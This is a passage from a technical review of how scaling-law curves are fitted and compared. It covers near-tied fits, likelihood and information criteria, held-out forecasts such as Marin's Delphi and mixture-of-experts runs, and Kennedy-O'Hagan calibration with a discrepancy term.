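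These factors are not certified, and they have two weaknesses with opposite effects. The computation needed for branch and bound grows steeply with the number of parameters. Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the minimum for the five-parameter formula but not the range of predictions at such tight tolerances, so they looked for the extreme curves by local search from 20 starting points. Local search can miss more extreme curves, so the true ranges at those thresholds are at least as wide as the ones they found.

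The thresholds were too generous, however. Branch and bound showed that the standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Where the standard fit is far from the minimum, many of the curves that match it are poor fits that a better optimiser would exclude. A finer grid of 32,768 starting points generally narrowed the ranges, but a finer grid is not guaranteed to help. On the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points led to a lower fitting loss than 3,125 did. The synthetic example proves that a large disagreement can remain at the true minimum, but how much of the 14-fold to 146-fold disagreement would remain there is unknown.

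### Whether likelihood separates such fits

All the curves for a given ladder are settings of one formula, so only the likelihood could tell them apart. With independent Gaussian errors of unknown variance, two settings whose squared errors differ by a fraction p have log-likelihoods that differ by

2 Δln ℓ = n ln(1 + p)

The usual cut-off for this quantity is 3.84, the 5% critical value of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With 50 runs, a 1% larger squared error gives only about 0.5. Reaching 3.84 with the same 1% difference would take about 386 runs, over two and a half times the number in the longest of the four ladders.

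When most residuals exceed the Huber loss's threshold, the loss implies a near-Laplace density, and the difference becomes roughly 2n ln(1 + p), where p is now the relative gap in fitting loss. A 1% gap then counts about twice as much, but the difference is still only 1.0 with 50 runs, and reaching the cut-off takes about 193 runs. For the two synthetic curves, with ten runs and a gap below 0.12%, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.01, so likelihood gives almost no basis for choosing between them.

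The same arithmetic is more useful for working backwards to choose the tolerance ε. For the prediction at one scale, the values within the 3.84 cut-off form an approximate 95% likelihood interval. Under the near-Laplace density, that cut-off corresponds to a tolerance of about 1.3% of the minimum fitting loss for Apple's 149 runs, 2.4% for Delphi's 81, and 21% for a ladder of ten. The 1% tolerance in the synthetic example was therefore much too strict to express the uncertainty in the parameters. A range that reflected this uncertainty would be wider, and errors shared between runs would widen it further.

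Likelihood can provide strong evidence against badly optimised fits. If the runs are independent, a fitting loss 180% above the minimum gives a difference of at least 167 on any of these ladders, so such a fit is not near-tied. A fit 2% above the minimum gives a difference between 3.2 and 5.9, which is borderline. But a researcher can use this evidence only after finding the better fit, because the likelihood of the standard fit alone doesn't show whether a better one exists. This is the practical reason to certify the minimum.

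Mlodozeniec and Frei leave open which noise distribution to assume, although they mention that in their experience, assuming errors on the logarithm of the loss led to better extrapolation than assuming errors on the raw loss. Their analysis also uses only one training run per configuration in each ladder. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would change both the best fit and the set of near-tied fits around it.

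### Delphi's accurate forecast

Marin used Delphi, one of the four ambiguous ladders, to make one of the most accurate published forecasts. It trained the suite with a fixed recipe that maps each compute budget to a model configuration and adjusts the learning rate by formula as the number of training tokens grows. The ladder has 81 small runs at seven compute budgets, and Marin held out seven larger runs, of up to 10^23 FLOP. Marin forecast the final loss of the largest run, which was trained on 600 billion tokens, to within 0.2%. Mlodozeniec and Frei used the same 81 runs and the same extrapolation factor of about 300, and found fits that disagree at least 14-fold.

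Part of the explanation is the unit of measurement. Near the target, a small error ΔL in the predicted loss corresponds to an error in equivalent compute of roughly

Δln C ≈ ΔL / [γ(L − E)]

where γ is the exponent of the curve in compute. The denominator is small because most of a large model's loss is irreducible and the rest falls slowly. On the curve L₁ above, at 300 times C₀, an error of 0.2% in loss is equivalent to about 7% in compute. An error of 1% is equivalent to a factor of about 1.4, and one of 5.5% to a factor of nearly 6. A forecast that looks almost exact in loss is thus merely good in compute, and a moderate disagreement in loss becomes an alarming one.

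The difference in units cannot fully explain this. On the same curve, a run with a fourteenth of the target's compute would have a loss about 9% higher, or about 45 times Marin's error. The most extreme fits to the Delphi ladder must therefore have been badly wrong about the large run, even when the error is measured in loss.

Those fits, however, came from a search for extremes. The near-tied fits have no probabilities attached, and we can't tell from the width of their range whether most of them cluster near the middle or spread out evenly. A forecast from near the middle can be very accurate even when the extremes are far away. Bayesian calibration would weight the fits by likelihood and prior, which is a reason to prefer a distribution to a range.

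Delphi's success therefore does not validate the other curves that fit its ladder about equally well. The controlled recipe probably helped by keeping the small and large runs on one smooth curve, but that alone does not determine which fitted curve to extrapolate.

Preregistration matters here because it prevents researchers from choosing the curve after seeing the result. A preregistered forecast can still be right by luck, and ruling that out requires more forecasts registered in advance.

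### Mixture-of-experts runs

Marin has since registered forecasts for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The first had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and also used 10^23 FLOP. Its preregistered loss was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the actual loss was within 1% of that prediction, so the error was at most about 0.023 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A second model, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it also came within 1% of its target.

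These results make pure luck a less likely explanation for Delphi, but "within 1%" is a looser standard than it sounds. If the mixture-of-experts curve resembles L₁, a prediction within 1% can still be off by a factor of 1.4 in equivalent compute. An error that large would not overturn the first model's theoretical speed-up over the dense Delphi recipe, which Hall puts at 6.7-fold, but it would hide an improvement of 10% or 20%. Many of the changes that developers use scaling laws to compare are about that size.

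A harder test is Marin's model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of its score on Paloma, a collection of texts for measuring loss, based on runs 300 times smaller. The team planned to keep improving the model during training, so Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance. Dial reports that pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, after changes to the data mixture and two extensions of the context length. Any gap between the forecast and the final loss therefore combines error in the curve with the effect of changing the recipe.

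Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, scored the forecast while the run was under way. Marin's scaling law extrapolated from four smaller runs. Fitting a three-parameter curve to four runs leaves one degree of freedom, so the residuals give almost no evidence about whether the curve is right. Over 14 checkpoints in roughly the first 15% of training, the law's average error was 0.058 nats. On 25 August, Li and Liu had frozen a rival forecast from TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting entries in tables of numbers. They gave it the same four runs plus five early measurements from the large run, and its average error was 0.022 nats. Without the five measurements, its error was 0.079 nats, worse than Marin's.

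The improvement thus came from data on the target run, which narrowed the choice between curves more than a better criterion applied to the four small runs did. Data from the target runs also helped for Delphi, where Li and Liu found that adding the first 20% of each large run's loss curve cut the error on the remainder by 56% on average. TabPFN also supplied a nominal 90% interval, which contained all 14 later checkpoints of the 535-billion-parameter run, whereas Marin's law came with no interval. Checkpoints from one run share most of their error, so this result is closer to one successful test of the interval than to 14 independent ones.

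## Rival loss formulas compared by RMSE, information criteria and held-out runs

Different parameter settings of a single formula often have RMSEs and likelihoods too close to choose between. Formulas of different shapes can fit the same runs with clearly different errors, which makes them easier to compare on the fitted runs. Several groups have also tested rival formulas on runs left out of the fit. From their results, we can count how often the formula with the lowest RMSE, or the best information criterion, also predicts the held-out runs best.

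In 2022, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argued in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that researchers should judge formulas by their error in extrapolation, not by how closely they fit the observed runs. One formula from that work, M4, keeps the loss between the floor E and L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, write a simple version as

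L(x) = E + (L₀ − E)/(1 + (x/x_c)^c)

where x is one measure of scale, x_c is the scale at which the curve turns over, and c sets its steepness. For next-token prediction, L₀ is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.4 for 32,000 tokens.

Caballero, Gupta, Rish and Krueger proposed broken neural scaling laws in the same year. These start from a power law with a floor and multiply it by one factor for each bend:

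L(x) = E + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Bend i lies at scale dᵢ, changes the exponent by cᵢ, and is sharper when fᵢ is smaller. A curve with k bends has 3 + 3k parameters and can fit plateaus, sudden drops and even a loss that rises for a while. AICc penalizes the extra parameters heavily when there are few runs. With 16 runs, a first bend has to cut RMSE by about 40% to improve AICc. The runs also contain no direct evidence of a bend beyond the largest run, so a forecast has to assume that the last slope continues.

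### Six formulas on nine datasets

Bryant and Liu wanted a formula for settings where data is scarce and a model sees each example many times. The Chinchilla formula is a poor fit there. Its predicted loss grows without limit as the data shrinks, it cannot represent overfitting, and it does not distinguish unique examples from repeated ones. Their replacement is

L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

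D counts unique examples, and T counts all examples seen, including repeats. The first term of h represents the effect of too small a model, the second too little training, and the third overfitting, which gets worse with model size. The formula is approximately the Chinchilla formula, with A = (L₀ − E)a and B = (L₀ − E)b, when h is small, the overfitting term is negligible, and the model sees each example once. The type of loss determines L₀, which leaves eight parameters to fit.

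They compared it with five existing formulas: the Chinchilla formula, M4, a broken law with two bends, a 2023 extension of the Chinchilla formula to repeated data by Muennighoff and colleagues, and Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Predictable Scale*. Four of the nine datasets came from their own training runs: simple networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), residual networks on small photographs (CIFAR-100), neural operators on a fluid-flow problem (Darcy), and small transformers on children's stories (TinyStories). The other five were published sets of 35 to 400 language-model runs.

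Bryant and Liu created the high-compute holdout by removing roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute. They fitted each formula to the rest and measured the RMSE of the log loss on the removed runs. A second holdout removed the runs with the most unique data. The table gives errors for three of the datasets, multiplied by 100 so that small values are roughly percentages. Each pair lists the in-sample RMSE first and the RMSE on the high-compute holdout second.

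| Formula | Parameters | Chinchilla runs | Farseer runs | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 0.9 / 2.2 | 13.7 / 16.7 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 1.7 | 8.5 / 7.9 |
| M4, data only | 3 | 6.4 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 10.4 | 20.0 / 33.1 |
| Broken law, two bends | 9 | 6.4 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 10.4 | 19.6 / 33.6 |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 26.1 / 12.7 |
| Bryant and Liu | 8 | 1.4 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 7.6 / 18.3 |

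Across the nine datasets and two holdouts, Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest median held-out error in 16 of 18 tests. In those 16, the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. Their formula also had the lowest in-sample RMSE of the six on every dataset, so choosing by RMSE alone would have picked the best forecasting formula in the same 16 tests. This comparison slightly favors RMSE, because the in-sample errors come from fits to all runs, including those held out in the forecasting tests. Even so, it is good evidence that a formula that fits better can also extrapolate better when the improved fit comes from a more suitable shape.

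RMSE was a weaker guide to the ranking of the five formulas other than Bryant and Liu's. Among those five, the formula with the lowest in-sample RMSE gave the best high-compute forecasts on five datasets, tied on one and missed on three. On TinyStories, for example, Farseer had the worst in-sample error but the second-best forecast, while the formula with the best in-sample error had the fourth-best forecast.

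Penalties for extra parameters would rarely have changed the choice of formula, since most of the gaps in RMSE are too large. The smallest dataset, with 35 runs, is an exception. Among the older formulas, Farseer had a slightly lower in-sample RMSE than Muennighoff's formula (0.019 against 0.020), but Muennighoff's formula predicted the held-out runs better (0.024 against 0.037). AICc adds 7.6 more points to Farseer's score for its two additional parameters and subtracts only about 3.6 for its lower RMSE, so AICc would have selected Muennighoff's formula. However, the holdout contained only four runs, and Bryant and Liu warn against reading much into narrow margins on this dataset.

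The broken law has six more parameters than M4 but fits the Chinchilla and Farseer runs no better, because both formulas received a single measure of scale while the loss depends on at least two. Broken laws suit curves along one axis, so this is a harsh test of them. Bryant and Liu also tried variants of their own formula. One removes a parameter by using a single exponent in the overfitting term instead of two. It slightly improved forecasts on some of the language-model datasets, but raised the held-out error on MNIST from 0.127 to 1.136.

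In some near-ties among these variants, the one with the lower in-sample RMSE had the higher held-out error. On Porian and colleagues' runs, the variant that replaces h/(1 + h) with 1 − e^(−h) had an in-sample RMSE of 0.046 and a held-out error of 0.074, while the single-exponent variant had 0.047 and 0.062.

Bryant and Liu report that all 16 wins were significant at p < 0.001, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They refitted the formulas to 200 random resamples of the training runs, counted how often theirs had the lower held-out error, and applied a sign test to the count. A win rate of 62% passes that test with 200 resamples, and 52% would pass with 10,000. The held-out runs stay the same, so the test shows that the result is stable when the training runs are resampled, but not that it would recur on new large runs.

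A formula can also have a low held-out error while its parameters remain uncertain. In the Chinchilla runs, each model sees each example once, so T equals D and the overfitting term can act as a second power law in the data. That term accounts for 64% of h at the centre of the dataset, although these runs were not designed to produce overfitting. The 95% range for the floor E is 0.42 to 1.88, which has little effect on forecasts just beyond the data but a large effect on forecasts hundreds of times beyond it.

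### Farseer and Skaling

The Chinchilla formula assumes that extra data helps a small model and a large one equally. Li and colleagues tested this by subtracting the loss at √2 times the data from the loss at the original amount, with the model size held fixed. Any part of the loss that depends only on model size cancels. The remaining difference fell as a power of D, but its size and exponent changed with N. They therefore let both vary:

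L(N, D) = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) · D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁))

The first term is the loss a model of size N would reach with unlimited data, and the second is the added loss from finite data. Li and colleagues report an average error of 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula on six test points outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters.

The fit had more freedom than its nine parameters suggest. Li and colleagues chose the functional forms of the exponent and the coefficient by trying up to 81 combinations of identity, logarithm and power functions in four positions and keeping the one with the smallest residuals. An information criterion that penalizes only the nine parameters doesn't account for this search. The test points provide a check on the search if Li and colleagues didn't use them to choose the forms.

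Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, let model size and data interact with only one parameter more than the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k = 1 recovers the Chinchilla formula. To see what k does, write u for the expression in brackets and differentiate once by N and once by D:

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k − 1)·u^(k−2) · (αA/N^(α+1)) · (βB/D^(β+1))

This derivative is zero when k = 1 and negative when k is between 0 and 1. A negative value means that extra data lowers the loss more in a larger model. Videau and colleagues estimated it from the Farseer runs without assuming any scaling formula, and found it mostly negative and nowhere zero. Their fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer runs and on SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs of their own. On the original Chinchilla runs and a set of losses on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new formula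 predicted about as well as the old one.

The next table gives average percentage errors. "Far" means runs with both larger models and more data than any in the fit. The sparse fits use only the low-compute edges of each grid, which cuts training compute about tenfold on the Farseer runs and fivefold on SK-Grid.

| Fit and test | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer runs, within range | 0.77 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
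| Farseer runs, larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer runs, more data | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer runs, far | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Farseer runs, sparse fit, far | 9.82 | 2.37 | 1.51 |
| SK-Grid, within range | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| SK-Grid, far | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |
| SK-Grid, sparse fit, far | 14.63 | 4.64 | 1.15 |

Skaling has the lowest error in every row, so again the formula that was best within the range was also best outside it. Skaling would have beaten the Chinchilla formula on any of the usual criteria. With the 302 Farseer runs used in the full fit, one extra parameter improves BIC if it lowers RMSE by more than about 1%, and Skaling nearly halved the error within the range. The size of that improvement did not reliably indicate how large the improvement would be further out. Skaling's error was only 6% lower than the Chinchilla formula's on the far Farseer runs,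 but 86% lower on SK-Grid.

Skaling's sparse fit also forecast the far Farseer runs better than its full fit (1.51% error against 2.31%), even though the full fit used more runs and larger ones. If the formula were exactly right, additional runs should help on average. The sparse fit's result varied by 0.67 points between repeats, so the difference may be chance, but it would also arise if the formula had slightly the wrong curvature and the extra runs moved the fit further from the true curve at the target.

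The two studies report similar far errors for the Chinchilla formula (2.68% and 2.46%), but their far errors for Farseer differ almost fivefold (0.50% and 2.43%). Videau and colleagues tried several optimisers, including the original fitting procedure, without obtaining a substantially better fit. Bryant and Liu restarted their optimiser 200 times for Farseer and only 30 times for other formulas, and found that Farseer fitted the Farseer runs better than the Chinchilla formula did. Farseer's poor results in the table may therefore come largely from the optimiser. Any ranking of formulas by RMSE, likelihood or held-out error also depends partly on how easily each formula can be fitted.

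The value of the loss floor, E, remains uncertain even under Skaling, the better formula. On the Farseer runs, E fell from 0.45 bits per character under the Chinchilla formula to 0.03 under Skaling, and on SK-Grid it fell from 1.75 to 1.14. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the true floor is near zero. A smaller k makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly at large scale. The additive Chinchilla formula can match this only with a higher floor, and none of their runs is large enough to distinguish a slower decline from a higher floor.

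### Testing the criteria directly

The comparisons so far involve large differences in RMSE. Information criteria matter most when the differences are small, and a few studies report what happened to forecasts in such cases.

Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, compared four optimisers on models with 51, 124 and 253 million parameters. They trained for between 1 and 256 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, which gave 76 final losses, and fitted seven formulas to them. Each formula had 17 to 21 parameters, a high number because some parameters were specific to each optimiser. Two formulas, one of them the Chinchilla formula, had RMSEs above 0.014 and AICc scores more than 220 points worse than the best. Everett and Qiu dropped these two and tested the other five on five kinds of holdout.

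All errors in the table are in thousandths of a unit of loss. The additive formulas here express training length as a multiple of the Chinchilla-optimal amount instead of in tokens. "Separate" means each optimiser has its own exponent for model size.

| Formula (parameters) | In-sample RMSE | AICc behind best | One training length | Longest run | Two longest | All longest at once | One model size |
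|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, shared (18) | 3.27 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 5.89 | 6.00 | 6.92 | 36.3 |
| Additive, separate (21) | 3.11 | 4.5 | 5.64 | 6.06 | 5.99 | 7.65 | 14.0 |
| Skaling, separate (21) | 3.08 | 2.9 | 5.94 | 5.99 | 5.49 | 7.70 | 184.5 |
| Skaling, shared (18) | 3.25 | 0 | 5.73 | 5.86 | 5.53 | 6.95 | 59.5 |
| Skaling, shared inner exponent (18) | 3.29 | 1.8 | 5.97 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 7.32 | 59.7 |

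The shared Skaling formula had the best AICc and BIC, and it gave the best predictions in one of five tests. The formula with the lowest RMSE also came first in one test. But in the three tests that withheld the longest runs, the Skaling formula was never more than 0.04 thousandths behind the best. The lowest-RMSE formula was the worst of the five formulas when all the longest runs were withheld.

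When Everett and Qiu fitted the two smaller model sizes and predicted the largest, the formula with the best AICc missed by 0.091 on average. The additive formula with separate exponents, which had the worst AICc of the five, missed by only 0.0045. The AICc scores gave no indication of this twentyfold difference in error. With only two sizes in the fit, the exponent for model size is barely identifiable, so the additive formula's success may be partly luck. Everett and Qiu therefore draw no conclusions about how the optimisers scale with model size.

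Three of those scores were also within 2 points of each other, so by Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb all three formulas have substantial support. Following the rule and keeping several formulas would have shown that their forecasts for a new model size disagree, which is hidden when only the formula with the lowest score is kept.

In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice with only 19 points. They trained models that make predictions from tables of data and recorded the best ROC AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, at each compute budget. For one type of training data, the score stayed flat at first, rose sharply, and then improved slowly. They fitted three curves and tested each by refitting it to the data up to each of seven earlier cut-offs and predicting later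 points.

| Curve | In-sample RMSE | Average error in backtests |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic | 0.0140 | 0.024 |
| Power law minus a logistic deficit | 0.0048 | 0.004 |
| Two logistics | 0.0038 | 0.008 |

The curve with the lowest RMSE had twice the backtest error of the curve with the next-lowest RMSE. Penalising extra parameters does not change which curve is selected. If we assume Gaussian errors and count seven parameters for the two logistics and six for the power law with a deficit, AICc favours the two logistics by about 2.7 points and BIC by about 5.9.

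Hog and colleagues chose the two logistics because they had the lowest fitting error and stayed below a known limit when extended to larger budgets. Each curve describes the best result with one restricted type of training data, so it should not exceed the best result over all types. The power law with a deficit exceeded that limit by up to 0.030 at larger budgets. It is legitimate to reject a curve whose forecast is known to be impossible, even if it has a good record over the range tested so far.

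The clearest conflict between AIC and forecast error comes from a toy system without neural networks. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (Rovai, 2026) studied programs that search for valid equations and add them to a growing set of rules. Rovai fitted the number of rules over time with a power law, a stretched exponential and a curve that levels off. On the first 100 steps of five long runs, the levelling curve had the best AIC in three runs, and the other two formulas had the best AIC in one each. Rovai then used those 100 steps to forecast the next 400 with the power law and the levelling curve. The power law had the smaller error in all five runs, between roughly a twentieth and a half of the levelling curve's error.

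AIC favoured the levelling curve in every run when the curves were fitted to all 500 steps. This is consistent with the forecasts, because the first 100 steps can be too few to determine a curve that describes all 500 well. The levelling curve flattened too soon when it was fitted only to the early steps.

Rovai repeated the exercise on the growth of two libraries of computer-checked mathematics. For code changes to mathlib, the levelling curve did best on both AIC and forecasting. For new files in mathlib, the levelling curve forecast about seven times better but had the worse AIC, because its optimiser had failed on the full series. For the Coq library, the stretched exponential had the lowest AIC and the power law had the best forecast. All these series are running totals, whose errors accumulate over time, so an AIC calculated as if the errors were independent greatly overstates the evidence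 for any curve.

*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* shows how AICc behaves with very few points. The study trained models on seven dataset sizes, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and used AICc to choose among four curves. The curve chosen for scaling with dataset size was a three-parameter power law with one smooth bend, where the exponent rises from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42. With seven points, RMSE must fall by about 63% for AICc to favor three curve parameters over two, so the evidence for a bend within the range is strong. It must fall by about 95% to justify going from three to four, and with five curve parameters AICc is undefined because its denominator is zero.

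The steeper slope, however, is estimated from only the two or three largest datasets. Ten times more data will cut the loss by about 60% if that slope continues, or by about 30% if the earlier slope returns. AICc on the seven points provides no evidence about which will happen.

The table shows how often the favoured formula also forecast best among those each study tested. It leaves out one of Rovai's five toy runs, in which AIC favoured a curve whose forecasts were not tested.

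| Study | Basis for the choice | Test | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | In-sample RMSE | Most compute, nine datasets | 8 of 9 |
| Bryant and Liu | In-sample RMSE | Most data, nine datasets | 8 of 9 |
| Everett and Qiu | In-sample RMSE | Five holdouts | 1 of 5 |
| Everett and Qiu | AICc and BIC | Five holdouts | 1 of 5 |
| Hog and colleagues | In-sample RMSE | Backtests | 0 of 1 |
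| Rovai, toy runs | AIC, first 100 steps | Next 400 steps | 1 of 4 |
| Rovai, maths libraries | AIC, whole series | Later months | 1 of 3 |

The rows are too few and too different to pool into a success rate. They suggest that the in-sample comparison worked when one formula fitted much better for a good reason, and was nearly useless when formulas fitted about equally well. Where the studies allow a comparison, AICc and BIC chose a slightly safer formula than RMSE did, but they were not reliably better at finding the best one.

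### Why a good score can come with a bad forecast

Information criteria estimate error within the range of the fitted runs, so they don't account for the prediction at the target scale. For example, let C₀ be the largest compute in the ladder. Adding the fixed term 10^(−6)·(C/C₀)² to a loss formula changes predictions within the ladder by at most a millionth and introduces no new parameter to estimate, so RMSE, AICc, BIC and the marginal likelihood all stay practically the same. At 300 times C₀, however, the term raises the predicted loss by 0.09. This term is contrived, but a slightly different floor or a bend just beyond the largest run can have a similar effect.

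The penalties also depend on how many parameters a formula has, regardless of how those parameters affect predictions outside the data. In Everett and Qiu's comparison, the additive and Skaling formulas with separate exponents both have 21 parameters, and their AICc scores differ by only 1.7. When predicting the largest model size from the two smaller ones, the additive formula had an error of 0.0045 and the Skaling formula had an error of 0.087.

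Cross-validation on randomly chosen runs estimates same-range error more directly, without assumptions about the noise distribution, but it too measures error only within that range. Bryant and Liu also divided each dataset at random into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. Among the six main formulas, the one with the lowest cross-validation error also forecast the high-compute runs best on five of nine datasets, with one tie, which is a worse record than in-sample RMSE's. On the Chinchilla runs, the formula that forecast best ranked third from last in cross-validation, mainly because its error reached 0.090 on one of the five parts.

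The marginal likelihood also depends on the prior. Skaling gives a simple example, because the Chinchilla formula is its special case k = 1. If the two formulas share priors for their other parameters, the Bayes factor in favour of the Chinchilla formula is the posterior density of k at 1 divided by its prior density at 1. Suppose the data give k = 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is plausible for data like the Chinchilla runs. The posterior density at 1 is then about 1.3.

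| Flat prior for k | Prior density at 1 | Bayes factor for the Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.1 | 1.67 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.05 | 26 |

Depending on the prior, the result ranges from slightly favouring the interaction to strongly rejecting it. A prior of 0 to 20 is too wide to be sensible, but a reasonable researcher could defend either of the others. The prior matters much less when the data clearly favour one formula. On the full set of Farseer runs, k was 0.41 and varied by only 0.01 between fits, and no reasonable prior would make the Chinchilla formula the better choice. The marginal likelihood therefore depends most on the prior when the formulas are nearly tied, which is when a forecaster most needs help choosing between them.

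### How far a holdout reaches

Holding out the largest runs tests a forecast outside the fitted range, which criteria computed within that range cannot do, but a common objection is that it tests only a modest extrapolation factor. Bryant and Liu calculate that the large runs used to test Farseer have only 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest run in the grid. The far runs for SK-Grid and the largest budget that Hog and colleagues predicted require extrapolating by a factor of about ten, compared with about 300 for Marin's forecast for Delphi.

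The difference matters when two fits are nearly tied. The curves L₁ and L₂ from the previous section differ by up to 0.9% within their ladder, by 0.4% at 1.7 times the ladder's largest compute, and by 1.3% at 5.4 times. A held-out run at 1.7 times would separate them no better than the fitted runs do. A run at 5.4 times could separate them, but only if the noise were well below 1%.

Errors can also grow quickly as a fit is extrapolated further. Li and colleagues predicted the loss of models with 6.4 billion parameters from progressively larger sets of smaller models. Farseer's error was 0.06% when the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion parameters and 0.60% when it stopped at 1.9 billion. Part of the increase is due to having fewer runs, but forecasters with a narrow range of model sizes also have fewer runs to fit.

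Repeating the holdout at several distances is more informative because it shows how the error grows. Bryant and Liu do something similar to get prediction intervals. They sort the runs by compute, fit the 40% that used the least, and record the errors on all the larger runs. They then repeat this, raising the cut-off in steps of 5 percentage points until it reaches 85%. The middle 90% of the recorded errors gives the interval around a new forecast. Unlike the spread of refitted curves, these errors include any systematic fault in the formula as well as noise. The interval relies on the next run's error resembling the recorded ones, which is reasonable for a run slightly larger than those in the ladder but has little support for one 300 times larger.

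## The simple machine: what a discrepancy term does inside and outside the data

Bryant and Liu collect a formula's past forecast errors so that their intervals allow for the formula being wrong. The alternative is to infer a discrepancy term from the same data as the parameters. Statisticians developed this idea for computer simulations of physical systems, well before it was used on AI training runs. The term's behaviour is easiest to see in a small artificial example where the truth is known.

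### Inferring parameters and discrepancy together

Before 2001, the usual way to calibrate a simulator was to adjust its unknown inputs until its output matched observations, then predict with the adjusted values as if they were exact. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) proposed predictions that include the remaining uncertainty about those inputs and correct for the error left at their best-fitting values. In its simplest form, the model has the same three parts as the scaling-law version, with a simulator in place of the loss formula. An observation at setting x is the simulator's output f(x, θ) plus a discrepancy δ(x) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The 2001 version also multiplies f by an unknown constant, which many later papers leave out.

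The discrepancy δ has a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The prior's mean is zero everywhere, and its standard deviation τ sets the discrepancy's typical size. The correlation between δ(x) and δ(x′) falls as x and x′ move apart.

Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, write out the joint posterior distribution. For given variances, its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

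‖y − f(θ) − δ‖²/(2σ²) + δᵀC⁻¹δ/(2τ²) − ln π(θ)

Here y, f(θ) and δ are lists of values at the n observed points, C is the matrix of correlations between those points, and π(θ) is the prior for the parameters. The first term penalises the part of the data that the simulator and discrepancy together don't explain, and the second penalises a discrepancy that is large or rough. A misfit can come from noise, the discrepancy or a wrong θ, and the posterior assigns a probability to each way of dividing the misfit among these three sources. A sampling algorithm draws many combinations of θ, δ and the variances from the posterior.

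One can also average over δ analytically, which makes the observations Gaussian around f(θ) with covariance τ²C + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Calibration with a Gaussian process therefore uses an ordinary likelihood with correlated neighbouring errors, so a smooth arc of residuals no longer counts as many independent pieces of evidence.

For a new setting x*, the mean prediction given θ and δ is

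f(x*, θ) + c*ᵀC⁻¹δ

where c* lists the correlations between x* and the observed points.

### A straight line through a curve

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested the method on what they called a simple machine, which turns an effort x into an amount of work

ζ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

The simulator is a straight line through the origin, f(x, b) = bx, which ignores friction. The slope b is a physical parameter with a true value of 0.65, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, before friction matters. A tuning parameter has no true value, and we adjust it only to improve the fit.

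Without a discrepancy term, calibration is linear regression through the origin. With unlimited observations spread evenly over a range, the slope converges to

b = ∫xζ(x)dx / ∫x²dx

and the answer depends on the range, because the curve bends. In slides on the work, O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives estimates for three ranges, with the posterior standard deviation in brackets.

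| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

On the range from 0.1 to 4, the true slope is 3 standard deviations away from the estimate with 11 observations and nearly 7 with 91, so more data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The one estimate close to 0.65 is close by luck, since tripling the observations on the same range moves it away again.

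Extrapolated to x = 6, the line with slope 0.565 predicts 3.39, but the machine produces 3.0. Unlimited data would reduce the stated uncertainty about the slope to zero, but the forecast would still be 13% too high.

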